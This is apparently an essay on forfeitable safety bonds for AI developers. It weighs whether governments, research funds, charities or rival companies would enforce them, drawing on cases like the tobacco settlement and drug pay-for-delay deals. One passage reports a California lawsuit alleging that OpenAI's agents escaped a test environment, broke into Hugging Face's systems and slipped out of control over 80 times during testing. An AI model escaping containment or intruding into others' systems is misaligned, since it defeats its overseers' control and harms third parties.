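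An AI agency would have fewer opportunities for this kind of abuse. Police can make many small seizures from people who can't afford to contest them, whereas a developer would spend millions defending a $500 million bond before an adjudicator. The agency could still pursue trivial breaches, as any claimant with a full share might.

Lemos and Minzner also worry that enforcers who keep the money will prefer a payment to an order that changes the offender's behavior. An agency might accept $400 million to end its claim and let the developer go on selling the model. That settlement would look like a success in the agency's annual report, so the contract should separate the decision about the money from any decision about the model.

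### Who enforces the AI laws?

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53, the state law that fines companies up to $1 million for breaking their own safety frameworks. The law doesn't give the attorney general's office a share of the fines or name a special fund for them, so the money presumably goes to the state's general fund.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar structure. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can charge them fees. Those fees could pay for monitoring, as an annual fee could under a bond. The law doesn't appear to give the attorney general's office a share of the penalties either.

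A $1 million penalty with a 60% chance of success is worth an expected $600,000, so even an office that kept the whole penalty would expect to lose money on any case that cost more than that. Both laws therefore rely on officials who have nonfinancial reasons to enforce them. A $500 million bond payable to California's treasury would not give those officials a financial reason either, but it would be easier to enforce if its trigger matched the law. If a court found that the developer had broken its own framework, that finding could then also prove the breach of the bond, and the second claim would cost very little.

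The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, more than the whole fictional bond.

In September 2026, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation does not appear to have led to a complaint, settlement or penalty so far. Even if the FTC found that a developer had misled the public about safety, it generally could not fine the developer for a first deception. It would usually obtain an order first, and could seek penalties if the developer then broke it.

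Facebook's case took that route. The company accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, ten times the fictional bond, for violating it. The money went to the US Treasury, so the FTC's officials collected it without keeping any. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient on the company and its executives.

### What would a government lose by claiming?

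A claim against a leading AI developer could harm a government's own interests more than a claim against most companies would. The US government wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and a finding that one of them had released an unsafe model would help its foreign competitors. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation. An official at an agency with such instructions might reasonably expect a bold claim to harm her career.

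The government is also a customer of AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A department that relied on a model for its daily work would not want a ruling that took the model out of service. It might ask the attorney general to wait, and the public might never hear of the request.

Tax revenue matters most to the government that hosts the developer's offices. Suppose that a state collects $300 million a year from a developer and its staff, and that claiming the bond adds a 20% chance that they leave. Over ten years, the state would expect to lose $600 million in tax, more than twice the $280 million it could expect from claiming.

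Only the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce SB 53, and he has already had to consider whether a developer would stay in the state. When he agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, he listed the company's commitment to remain in California among the concessions he had won.

A state may also have to worry about the federal government's response. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A state that claimed $500 million from a developer the administration favoured might provoke a similar threat.

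Officials differ in what they stand to lose by collecting. A governor may worry about jobs and a defence secretary about contracts, while an elected attorney general can win votes by taking on an unpopular company. This is a reason to give the right to claim to an official who is not responsible for economic growth or procurement. The contract could also name a government elsewhere. The European Commission had no jobs in Cork to protect, and it pursued Apple when Ireland would not. But a foreign government that claimed money from an American developer would have to consider the risk of American tariffs.

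A government can also make side deals that would be illegal bribes if the benefit went to an official personally. For example, it could drop its claim in return for the developer's promise to build a data centre in the state. The governor would announce the new jobs, and the unsafe model would stay on sale. The developer may have planned to build the data centre anyway, in which case the deal would cost it nothing extra.

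A hostile government could instead provoke a breach to collect the bond. For example, an administration quarrelling with a developer over a military contract could demand early access to a model, press the developer to deploy it quickly, and then claim that the deployment broke the safety policy. Few other beneficiaries have so much power to provoke a breach. The bond contract could excuse deployments that the government ordered, and it should not let the government appoint the adjudicator.

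### The case for a government

The best argument for naming a government as recipient is that it can investigate. An attorney general can demand documents and question employees under oath. A charity without these powers might never prove a breach the developer kept secret. However, a government that sues only as a party to a contract may have no more power to obtain evidence than any other litigant. Its investigative powers usually depend on a suspected violation of law, which is another reason to match the bond's trigger to a statute such as SB 53.

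A charity named in a five-year bond might close or change its mission before the developer breaks its promise, but California will almost certainly still have an attorney general. A new attorney general can also bring a claim that her predecessor ignored, so a developer that has kept one official quiet with favours may have to win over another after an election. But a settlement her predecessor signed would bind her, which is another reason to send every alleged breach to the adjudicator.

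The public can also see more easily whether a government has collected. The Irish auditor accounted for the money in the Apple escrow, and the DPC publishes the status of every fine it imposes. Some press coverage of those fines, such as The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), relied on freedom-of-information requests. A private charity would not usually have to answer such a request.

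But these records start when an agency imposes a fine, so they omit any breach that officials chose not to investigate. The contract could require the trustee to publish every allegation it receives, perhaps after a short delay to protect security details, along with the government's written reasons for any decision not to claim the bond. It could also let a court review those reasons, or allow a private party to sue in the government's name for a share of the money, as some American laws do.

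## Would a safety research fund or a charity claim against a developer it depends on?

A fund that pays for AI safety research would understand a breach better than almost any other recipient. Its staff could read a developer's safety report, notice that a promised safeguard was missing and explain to an adjudicator why that mattered. They would also know how to spend $500 million. But AI developers finance some of this research and control the models that researchers study. A charity with no connection to AI, such as a children's hospital, has fewer ties to developers but could hardly tell whether one had kept its promise.

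### What safety researchers get from developers

The AI Safety Fund, which seems like a natural recipient, is managed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those four companies and several philanthropies. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. If OpenAI named the fund as its beneficiary, an association that OpenAI helped to found would decide whether to claim against OpenAI. The other members might like to see a competitor lose $500 million, but each would know that the next claim could be against its own bond.

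Naming one of the fund's grantees instead would not remove the tie. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. The grantees include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and two other specialist groups, FAR.AI and SecureBio.

Developers also pay into a British government programme, the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million in February 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety*, 2026), about a fifth of a total of just over £27 million. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects the programme selects. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) names Anthropic,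 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as other backers.

Groups that test models for dangerous abilities have adopted opposite rules about payment. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. An earlier post by its founder, Barnes, described a looser policy that barred donations from senior decision-makers at the companies and kept those from other employees below half of METR's funding. METR still gets free use of the developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens".

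Apollo Research charges developers a fair market price for its evaluations because it believes testers should earn their living like auditors. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group also refuses grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates, outside its contracts with them, and refuses work where its pay depends on the result.

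Apollo's and METR's rules could make it awkward for them to be beneficiaries. Apollo would evaluate a model knowing that finding a breach might bring it $500 million, which is close to what its second rule forbids. METR would have to decide whether a developer's forfeited money counts as funding from an AI company. The groups best qualified to spot a breach might therefore turn the role down, with good reason.

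The founders' personal fortunes may matter more than company grants. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably Anthropic shares. A research fund that hopes for some of that money has reason to keep the founders' goodwill and to want the share price to stay high.

### Would these ties keep a fund quiet?

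The known grants are far too small to deter a fund from claiming a $500 million bond. A fund with the full share expects to gain $280 million from claiming, after legal costs. That is more than twenty times everything the AI Safety Fund had announced, and nearly forty times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. Even if the fund expected no developer to give it a grant again, it would still gain far more than it lost.

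A claimant's ties to the developer matter more when its stake is smaller. With a 10% share of the same $500 million bond, the fund expects to gain $10 million. Losing a grant the size of OpenAI's would cancel three quarters of that, and the fund would also have to weigh losing everything else the developer provides. The expected gain is the same for a full share of a $50 million bond if the case costs as much to bring. A first bond would probably be much smaller than $500 million, so a fund's dependence on the developer could well decide whether anyone enforces it.

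Model access is harder to replace than money. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, none of it from AI companies, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, but donors can't give it early access to an unreleased model. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied a version without the usual safety restrictions and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR disclosed at the top of the post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the post.

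An evaluator may know more about a breach than any other outsider and still need the developer's permission to describe it, which is a problem for any claim. A bond contract should therefore allow the claimant to give evidence to the trustee or the adjudicator despite any confidentiality agreement. The developer would probably insist that the evidence be kept from the public, and a claim could proceed on those terms.

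Dependence on a developer does not always prevent a claim against it. California has more at stake in the AI industry than any research fund, yet its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies drew $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped to turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. But the attorney general is elected and can win votes with such a suit, an incentive that the director of a research fund lacks.

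### Research that the developer would have paid for anyway

A developer may not much mind paying for safety research, and the earlier case in which it valued half of the recipient's work showed how far that weakens the threat of forfeiture. In its announcement, OpenAI calls independent research essential. But it gave $7.5 million rather than $75 million, so it presumably thought the next dollar would bring it less than a dollar's worth of benefit, though we can't tell how much less.

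The developer can also recover part of the loss by cutting its existing grants to outside safety researchers. If it forfeits $500 million and then stops giving $10 million a year for five years, it saves $50 million, so its net loss and the net gain to safety research are both $450 million. Judging by the published grants, few developers could save much more than that this way.

The larger risk is that the developer would cut its own safety research. A developer that spends $200 million a year on safety staff could shrink that team by a quarter and recover another $250 million over five years. The developer's net loss would then be only $200 million, and the forfeiture would have moved research away from the people with the best access to its models. Outsiders might not notice, because developers don't generally publish their safety budgets. A clause could require the developer to maintain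 its safety spending, but the developer could easily evade it by relabelling other work as safety.

A better approach is to restrict the recipient to research that the developer would never have paid for itself. For example, methods for detecting whether a company has trained a more powerful model than it admits are useful to the public but not to the company. Since the developer would have no budget of its own for such work, it could not save money by cutting that budget.

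### A fund that earns more when safety fails

A research fund financed by forfeited bonds receives more money when developers commit more breaches. Suppose five developers each post a $500 million bond, each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, and the fund brings a claim every time. If each claim has a 60% chance of success, the fund can expect $30 million a year before legal costs. If its research cut each developer's chance of a breach to 0.2%, it could expect $3 million.

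Safety research includes designing the tests that decide whether a model is dangerous, and a fund that collects when models fail has an interest in tests that more models fail. This seems a more likely problem than sabotage, since I doubt that many safety researchers would sabotage a model to pay for their next project. The fund's experts may sincerely believe in strict tests, and nobody could prove that the money had swayed them, but the developer would still suspect it and could use the suspicion to attack a valid claim. The contract should therefore bar the fund and its grantees from writing the tests that trigger forfeiture.

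Irregular income is also hard to spend well. The Alignment Project spread its £27 million over 60 projects in eight countries, and its largest grants were £1 million each. Even if every grant were that large, a $500 million forfeiture would pay for more than 370 projects. The AI Safety Fund chose from a little over 100 proposals. A fund that received the bond in one payment would have to either lower its standards or save most of the money for later years, and saving it is clearly better.

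### The foundation that tobacco companies had to pay for

The American tobacco settlement of 1998, which gave 46 states their annual payments, also created an anti-smoking charity, the American Legacy Foundation. The companies had to give it $250 million over ten years and another $1.45 billion over five years for public education. Associations of state officials filled some of the seats on its board, those directors chose the rest, and the companies had no seats.

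The foundation harshly criticized the companies that paid for it. Its "truth" campaign, aimed at teenagers, showed young people piling 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters in New York, one for each American killed by smoking every day. In a radio advertisement, a man telephoned Lorillard, one of the four companies, and offered to sell it dog urine, saying that urine and cigarettes both contain urea.

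The settlement barred the foundation from using the education money for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. Early in 2002 Lorillard gave notice that it would sue under this clause, and the foundation sued first in Delaware for a ruling that its advertisements were allowed. The foundation won in 2005. The state's Supreme Court upheld the result in *Lorillard v American Legacy Foundation* (2006), holding that the advertisements were neither vilification nor a personal attack in the ordinary meaning of those words.

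This is encouraging evidence for a research fund, because a body funded by the companies it targeted attacked them anyway. I think it could do so mainly because the companies owed the money. A developer that gives grants can decline to renew them without explanation, but Lorillard could not skip a payment just because it disliked an advertisement. It did sue over a restriction in the contract, which kept the foundation in litigation for more than four years. A developer might ask the beneficiary of its bond for a similar promise of polite behaviour, and the beneficiary should refuse.

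After 2003 the companies owed further education payments only for years in which the manufacturers in the settlement held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Smaller manufacturers had undercut them on price, so their share fell below that level and the large payments stopped. The foundation, now called Truth Initiative, survived because it had saved and invested part of the early money.

The case tests only part of what enforcing a bond requires. The foundation had to criticise the companies, and it did, but it never had to prove a breach, pay for a claim against them or turn down a settlement offer.

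### A charity with nothing to do with AI

A children's hospital or a malaria charity may need a developer's money even though it does not need access to unreleased models. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion, initially to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Many medical charities could hope for a grant from it, so the drafters of a bond would have to check each charity's ties to the developer.

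The bigger obstacle is that the hospital knows little about AI safety. Nobody there reads safety reports, so it might first hear of a breach from a newspaper. Its board would then have to risk $20 million of patients' money on a 60% chance of winning, in a subject that no member understood. An outside funder could take over the cost, as with any poor claimant, but would first have to find the breach and persuade the hospital to agree.

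The payment might also feel like a gift. The founders of Euzoia, an app that sends users' lost stakes to highly effective charities, concede that this weakens a commitment contract, since paying a charity you admire hurts less than paying a group you oppose. They recommend staking more. If a developer valued each dollar to the charity at 20 cents, it would have to post $625 million to feel a loss of $500 million. That would cost it about $6 million a year in forgone returns, which is cheap. The effect may be small anyway, because stickK's dieters lost nearly as much weight with a charity as the recipient as with a group they opposed.

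It would be much larger for some of the people who run AI companies. Suppose a founder owns 1% of the developer and has pledged 80% of his wealth to global health. Forfeiture lowers the value of his shares by $5 million, so he loses $1 million and his chosen causes lose $4 million. If the bond goes to one of those causes, it receives $500 million, nearly all of it at the other shareholders' expense, so the breach greatly advances his own goals. A developer with founders like this should name a charity that they have never supported and have little interest in supporting.

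Unless the contract forbids it, the developer could use the forfeited payment as publicity, announcing "our $500 million commitment to children's health" and sending its chief executive to open the new wing. The contract can require the trustee to make the payment in its own name and state publicly that it is a forfeiture, and can forbid the developer to claim naming rights. A tax deduction could also reduce the penalty. If the developer could deduct the payment from profits taxed at the American federal rate of 21%, its loss would fall to $395 million. This could happen with other private recipients too, but a payment to a charity gives the developer more ways to argue for a deduction.

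### Fines and settlements that have gone to charities

After regulators fined several banks for rigging Libor, an interest rate that banks used to price loans, the British Treasury gave hundreds of millions of pounds of the proceeds to armed forces charities, emergency services and other good causes. George Osborne, then chancellor, presented this as taking money from people who had shown the worst values and giving it to people who had shown the best. The government chose the charities and announced the grants, so the banks got no credit for generosity.

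The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of the Libor Fund* (2017) found that the government could not yet confirm what the grants had achieved, or that every charity had spent its money as intended. Regulators caught the banks without the charities' help, and the banks would have had to pay whoever received the money. The scheme therefore supports naming a charity as a passive recipient, but it offers no evidence on whether a charity would press a claim.

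In American class actions, the company paying a settlement can help choose the charities that receive it. If the sum is too small to divide among millions of people, a court may approve payments to related charities instead, a practice called cy pres. Google agreed to settle a privacy case this way for $8.5 million. About $5.3 million was to go to six organisations and more than $2 million to the lawyers, while roughly 129 million users would get nothing. Objectors pointed out that Google already supported some of the recipients and that others were universities the lawyers had attended. The Supreme Court sent the case back in *Frank v Gaos* (2019) without deciding whether such settlements are fair, though Justice Clarence Thomas would have rejected this one. Google later settled for $23 million, with payments to users.

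An earlier privacy settlement, for $9.5 million, was still more favorable to Facebook. About $6.5 million went to a new online privacy foundation whose first board included Facebook's director of public policy. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed in 2013 that the Supreme Court should not hear a challenge to the settlement, but wrote that the Court might need to consider the limits of such awards in future.

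In *Dennis v Kellogg* (2012), Kellogg had agreed to settle claims about its cereal advertising partly by giving $5.5 million of food to charities. A federal appeals court noted that Kellogg already donated food every year, and asked whether the settlement donations would be extra or could include ones the company had already budgeted for. It also asked about tax deductions. The court rejected the settlement, mainly because feeding the poor had little to do with false advertising.

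In all three cases the defendant took part in choosing the recipient, and a developer negotiating a bond would too. It would probably suggest a charity it likes. The developer would have less influence if someone else drew up a list of possible recipients and the trustee picked from it after the forfeiture.

If the US Justice Department brought the claim, it might not be allowed to send the money to a charity. Some of its settlements with banks after the 2008 financial crisis encouraged donations to housing and legal-aid groups, and Republicans in Congress complained that the banks received $2 of credit for each $1 they donated. Attorney General Jeff Sessions banned most payments to outside groups in 2017. Merrick Garland lifted the ban in 2022, provided that the payment was strongly connected to the violation and the department did not pick the recipient. Pam Bondi restored the ban in February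 2025. These rules do not cover a private claimant, but if a bond relied on the department to collect for a charity, a change in policy could make it unworkable two years after the developer signed it.

### Groups that accuse developers for nothing

Some non-profits already look for broken safety promises with no prospect of payment. The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its defence depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

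In September the Midas Project went further, saying that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra lacked the risk levels described in OpenAI's new framework. That framework, published in May, assigns every new model a risk level in each of four categories, including loss of control. According to the Romanian outlet Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and was complying with the law. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

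For this group, *G* evidently exceeds *c* + *R* with no award at all. But *c* is small when the work is reading published documents and writing to the press. A contested claim would cost $20 million, and public documents don't always settle the question. Gallagher describes how the group asked Google about a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google's policy calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, so the old evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations which showed the release was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that users had been running a new model all along. An outsider couldn't find out more without the power to demand records.

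California did use those powers against OpenAI in a lawsuit in November, though over a different matter. The suit centres on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint also alleges that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control more than 80 times during testing. That figure came from what OpenAI itself told the state's lawyers, and no charity could have obtained it. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that every major developer faces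 the same challenge and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Criticising a developer can harm even a group that takes no money from it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counts at least seven non-profits among them. One was Encode, which had helped draft SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's officer came to his home with a demand for his communications about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the Midas Project received a nearly identical demand, which also covered its communications with journalists. Both groups denied that Musk funded them.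 Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena.

OpenAI denied that it was intimidating anyone. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the litigation, that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard practice. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told The Decoder that the company wanted transparency about funders who might own stakes in rivals. Some people inside OpenAI were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

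Whatever OpenAI intended, a small charity considering a claim on a bond would have to allow for legal bills and lost insurance, so *R* is above zero even for a charity with no ties to the developer. These costs did not stop the Midas Project, which made all of its SB 53 allegations after the subpoena, but they might have stopped a charity with more to lose or a more cautious board. OpenAI's question about funding would be fair to ask any claimant, since a competitor could easily pay a charity's legal costs to harm the developer.

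### Can the contract make a dependent recipient claim?

**An endowment** would replace the grants that a recipient might lose. A fund that receives $5 million a year from developers would need about $100 million, invested at 5%, to replace that income. The developer could pay for the endowment when it posts the bond, but this would not add to deterrence because the developer would not get the money back however it behaved. Philanthropists could pay instead, and METR's fundraising suggests that some would. An endowment is hardly worth funding if the recipient would get all of a $500 million bond, because the award would be far larger than the grants. It makes more sense if the bond or the recipient's share is small.

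An endowment does not guarantee access to models. The contract could require the developer to keep giving the claimant access on the same terms until two years after a ruling, and have the trustee pay for the computing time, but the developer's engineers could still become slow to answer the claimant's emails.

**A fixed duty to claim** takes the decision away from the people who would suffer for making it. The contract might require the fund to file a claim within 60 days if an outside auditor reports a missing safeguard. The director could then truthfully tell the developer that she had no choice, which should limit the damage to the relationship. An outsider's finding has to trigger the duty, because if the fund's own finding triggered it, the fund could avoid claiming by not looking for problems.

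Somebody must also enforce the duty. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and the Charity Commission does so in England. English charity trustees generally cannot give up a valuable legal claim out of goodwill without permission, although they may settle one if they reasonably think doing so serves the charity. These rules would make it risky for a charity to drop a strong claim as a favour, but a fund that files on time, hires one junior lawyer and loses would still have done its duty on paper. The trustee should therefore pay for the case from a reserve and choose the lawyers.

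If the trustee divided the $500 million among 1,000 charities, each would get $500,000. No charity would gain enough to have a reason to provoke a breach, or need to find a use for half a billion dollars. The developer could not get much publicity from the payments or offset them by cutting its own donations by the same amount. It would also struggle to frighten a thousand organisations by withholding grants.

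But none of the listed recipients would claim, because each could expect only $300,000 from a case that costs $20 million. This volunteer's dilemma would leave the bond unenforced no matter how clear the breach was. The arrangement works only if the contract gives somebody outside the list the right to claim and the money to pay for it.

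## Would a rival AI company enforce, and at what cost?

A competing developer has money and expertise that a charity lacks. Google, Anthropic or xAI could easily pay $20 million to bring a claim, and each employs people who run the same kinds of safety tests as the accused developer. A competitor can also win customers from that developer. If a successful claim brought the competitor $200 million of extra profit, a 60% chance of success would justify the $20 million cost even if the competitor received none of the bond.

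A developer might also hate losing its money to a competitor, but the effect on *k* is probably small, because companies that raise tens of billions of dollars can buy the chips they want without a forfeited bond. The main argument for naming a rival is that it would enforce the bond.

Some rivals are also investors, as Google is in Anthropic and Microsoft is in OpenAI. Suppose a claimant holds 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and a ruling against the developer would lower that value by 2%. The claimant would lose $1 billion on its shares, twice the size of the bond, so it would not file a claim.

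### Drug companies that took money to stop

Since 1984, American drug law has rewarded competitors for enforcing a rule. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug before the patents expire must declare that the patents are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. The patent holder usually sues. To encourage these challenges, the law gives the first generic company to file 180 days in which no other generic company may compete with it. According to the FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), generic companies won 73% of the cases that courts decided between 1992 and June 2002.

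Many patent holders found it cheaper to pay the challenger to delay its generic. About a year after generics arrive, pharmacists fill 90% of the drug's prescriptions with them, at prices 85% lower. A drug that sold $1 billion a year therefore loses $900 million in sales, but the generic companies take in only $135 million. Patients and insurers save the other $765 million. If the patent holder and the challenger keep generics off the market, they can split that $765 million. For the same reason, a developer can buy off a claimant with a small share of the bond.

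The FTC counted 66 such deals between the 2004 and 2009 fiscal years. On average, they delayed generics nearly 17 months longer than settlements without a payment. The agency estimated that they cost consumers $3.5 billion a year, though the figure could be anywhere from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion under other reasonable assumptions.

The 180-day reward made the problem worse. Later challengers had to wait until the first one had sold its copy for 180 days, so a patent holder could block them all by paying the first one to delay. The FTC called this a "cork in the bottle". Of the 66 deals, 51 were with the first challenger. A bond that gives one rival the sole right to claim has the same flaw, which is a reason to let the right pass to someone else after 90 days.

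The payment didn't have to be cash. In about a quarter of settlements with first challengers, the patent holder promised not to launch its own generic version, which left the challenger with more of the market. AI developers could offer each other computing capacity or a licence, or agree to end a lawsuit.

In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that paying a challenger to stay out of the market can break antitrust law. JD Supra's *FTC Report Tallies Hatch-Waxman Settlements in First Full Year After Actavis* explains that courts must examine a large, unjustified payment under the rule of reason, weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. The table combines counts from IPWatchdog for 2012 to 2014 with FTC figures for later years.

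| Fiscal year | Settlements with both a payment and a delay | Of these, more than small legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40 | – |
| 2013 | 29 | – |
| 2014 | 21 | – |
| 2015 | 14 | 5 |
| 2016 | 30 | 1 |
| 2017 | 20 | 3 |

The rise in 2016 came from payments for litigation costs, which the Court had said might be justified. These payments averaged $2.85 million, and none exceeded $7 million. The FTC also saw more settlements in 2016 with "possible compensation", meaning terms that might work as a payment without looking like one. Still, the large open payments had almost disappeared.

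The FTC could do this because a 2003 law requires drug companies to send it their settlements within ten days. A bond contract could require the developer and the claimant to send the trustee every agreement they make with each other. But the trustee would have no power to search for an agreement they hid.

### Import duties for the companies that complained

When foreign companies "dump" goods, meaning that they sell them in the United States below their price at home or below cost, the US government can charge an extra duty. The Treasury used to keep the money. In 2000 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which gave it only to the American producers that had supported the dumping complaint.

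The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2005 that about $1 billion had gone to 770 companies in four years. Nearly half went to five of them. The largest recipient was Timken, which makes bearings.

The payments do not seem to have caused a lasting rise in complaints. The World Trade Organization counted 47 new US anti-dumping investigations in 2000 and more than 70 in 2001, but a slump in the steel industry explains much of that increase. The number fell to 35 in 2002 and 12 in 2005, while the payments were still available. A producer's main reward for complaining was always the duty itself, which made its competitors' goods more expensive, and the government payment was extra. Rival AI developers may likewise claim when it helps their business, whatever share of the bond they receive.

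The money gave producers that would otherwise have stayed neutral a clearer reason to support complaints that others had started. A complaint needs the support of companies that make at least 25% of the industry's American output. A World Trade Organization panel objected to this incentive in 2002. The organization's Appellate Body rejected that objection in January 2003 because the treaty requires only that enough producers support a complaint, whatever their reasons. It still ruled against the Byrd Amendment because the payments were an additional measure against dumping that the treaties did not allow.

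Arbitrators then let eight of the complaining members, including the European Union and Canada, retaliate with duties of their own. Each could collect duties worth up to 72% of the annual payments that came from duties on its exports. Congress repealed the amendment in February 2006 but kept paying out duties on goods that entered the country before October 2007.

American courts were more tolerant of the payments. SKF, a bearing maker that had opposed a complaint and received none, argued that the law punished it for its opinion. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2009, treating the payments as a reward for helping to enforce trade law.

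Competitors also sometimes took money to stay quiet. American producers can ask the government to review an exporter's duty rate each year, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2011 that Chinese furniture makers were paying American competitors to leave them out of the reviews.

### Finance ministers who might be next

Countries that use the euro promised to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Under the original rules, a country that persistently broke the promise had to pay a deposit, which became a fine if it had not corrected the deficit after two years. The fine could reach 0.5% of GDP a year. The euro countries without excessive deficits would share the fine in proportion to their national income.

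In November 2003 the European Commission asked finance ministers to give France and Germany formal notice, the last step before sanctions. The ministers put both cases on hold. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain wanted to go ahead, but Italy and Portugal were among the countries that voted for leniency. The maximum fine for Germany that year would have been about €11 billion, of which Italy could have expected roughly €4 billion.

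Portugal and Italy both had reason to fear the same treatment. Ministers had found Portugal in breach a year earlier, and Italy was close to the limit. Later revisions showed that Italy had exceeded it in 2003. Italy's maximum fine would have been about €6.5 billion, so a lenient precedent could have been worth more to it than a share of Germany's fine. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own.

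The ministers had other possible motives. Some thought that fining a government already short of money would make its deficit worse, and any fine was at least two years away. The European Court of Justice annulled part of the ministers' decision in 2004, but it couldn't make them vote for sanctions.

In 2011 the EU redirected fines to the euro area's rescue fund and decided that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of countries voted against it. When Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, the Commission proposed fines of zero. It was no more willing to enforce the rules than the countries' peers had been.

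### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promise

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest AI example of a rival trying to enforce a developer's promise. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, a year after starting xAI, and alleged that OpenAI's leaders had promised to keep it a non-profit and then enriched themselves by creating a for-profit business.

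Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that Musk asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm, remove its two leaders and undo its restructuring. None of that money would have gone to him. OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk said he was protecting charities from looting. On either account, he had a strong enough reason to sue without being paid.

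Being a competitor did not give Musk the right to enforce OpenAI's founding promise. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took the view that Musk could sue over the promise because he had donated money, but could not personally sue over harm to competition because any harm fell on xAI. OpenAI later argued that he had lost the right to sue over the promise by donating through an intermediary, but she disagreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Google never donated, so it would have had no such case. A bond contract that names a rival as claimant avoids this problem.

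The judge noticed Musk's business interests but did not reject the case because of them. In February 2025, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. She wrote that the offer undermined his claim that moving the assets would do irreparable harm. At the trial, she called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*.

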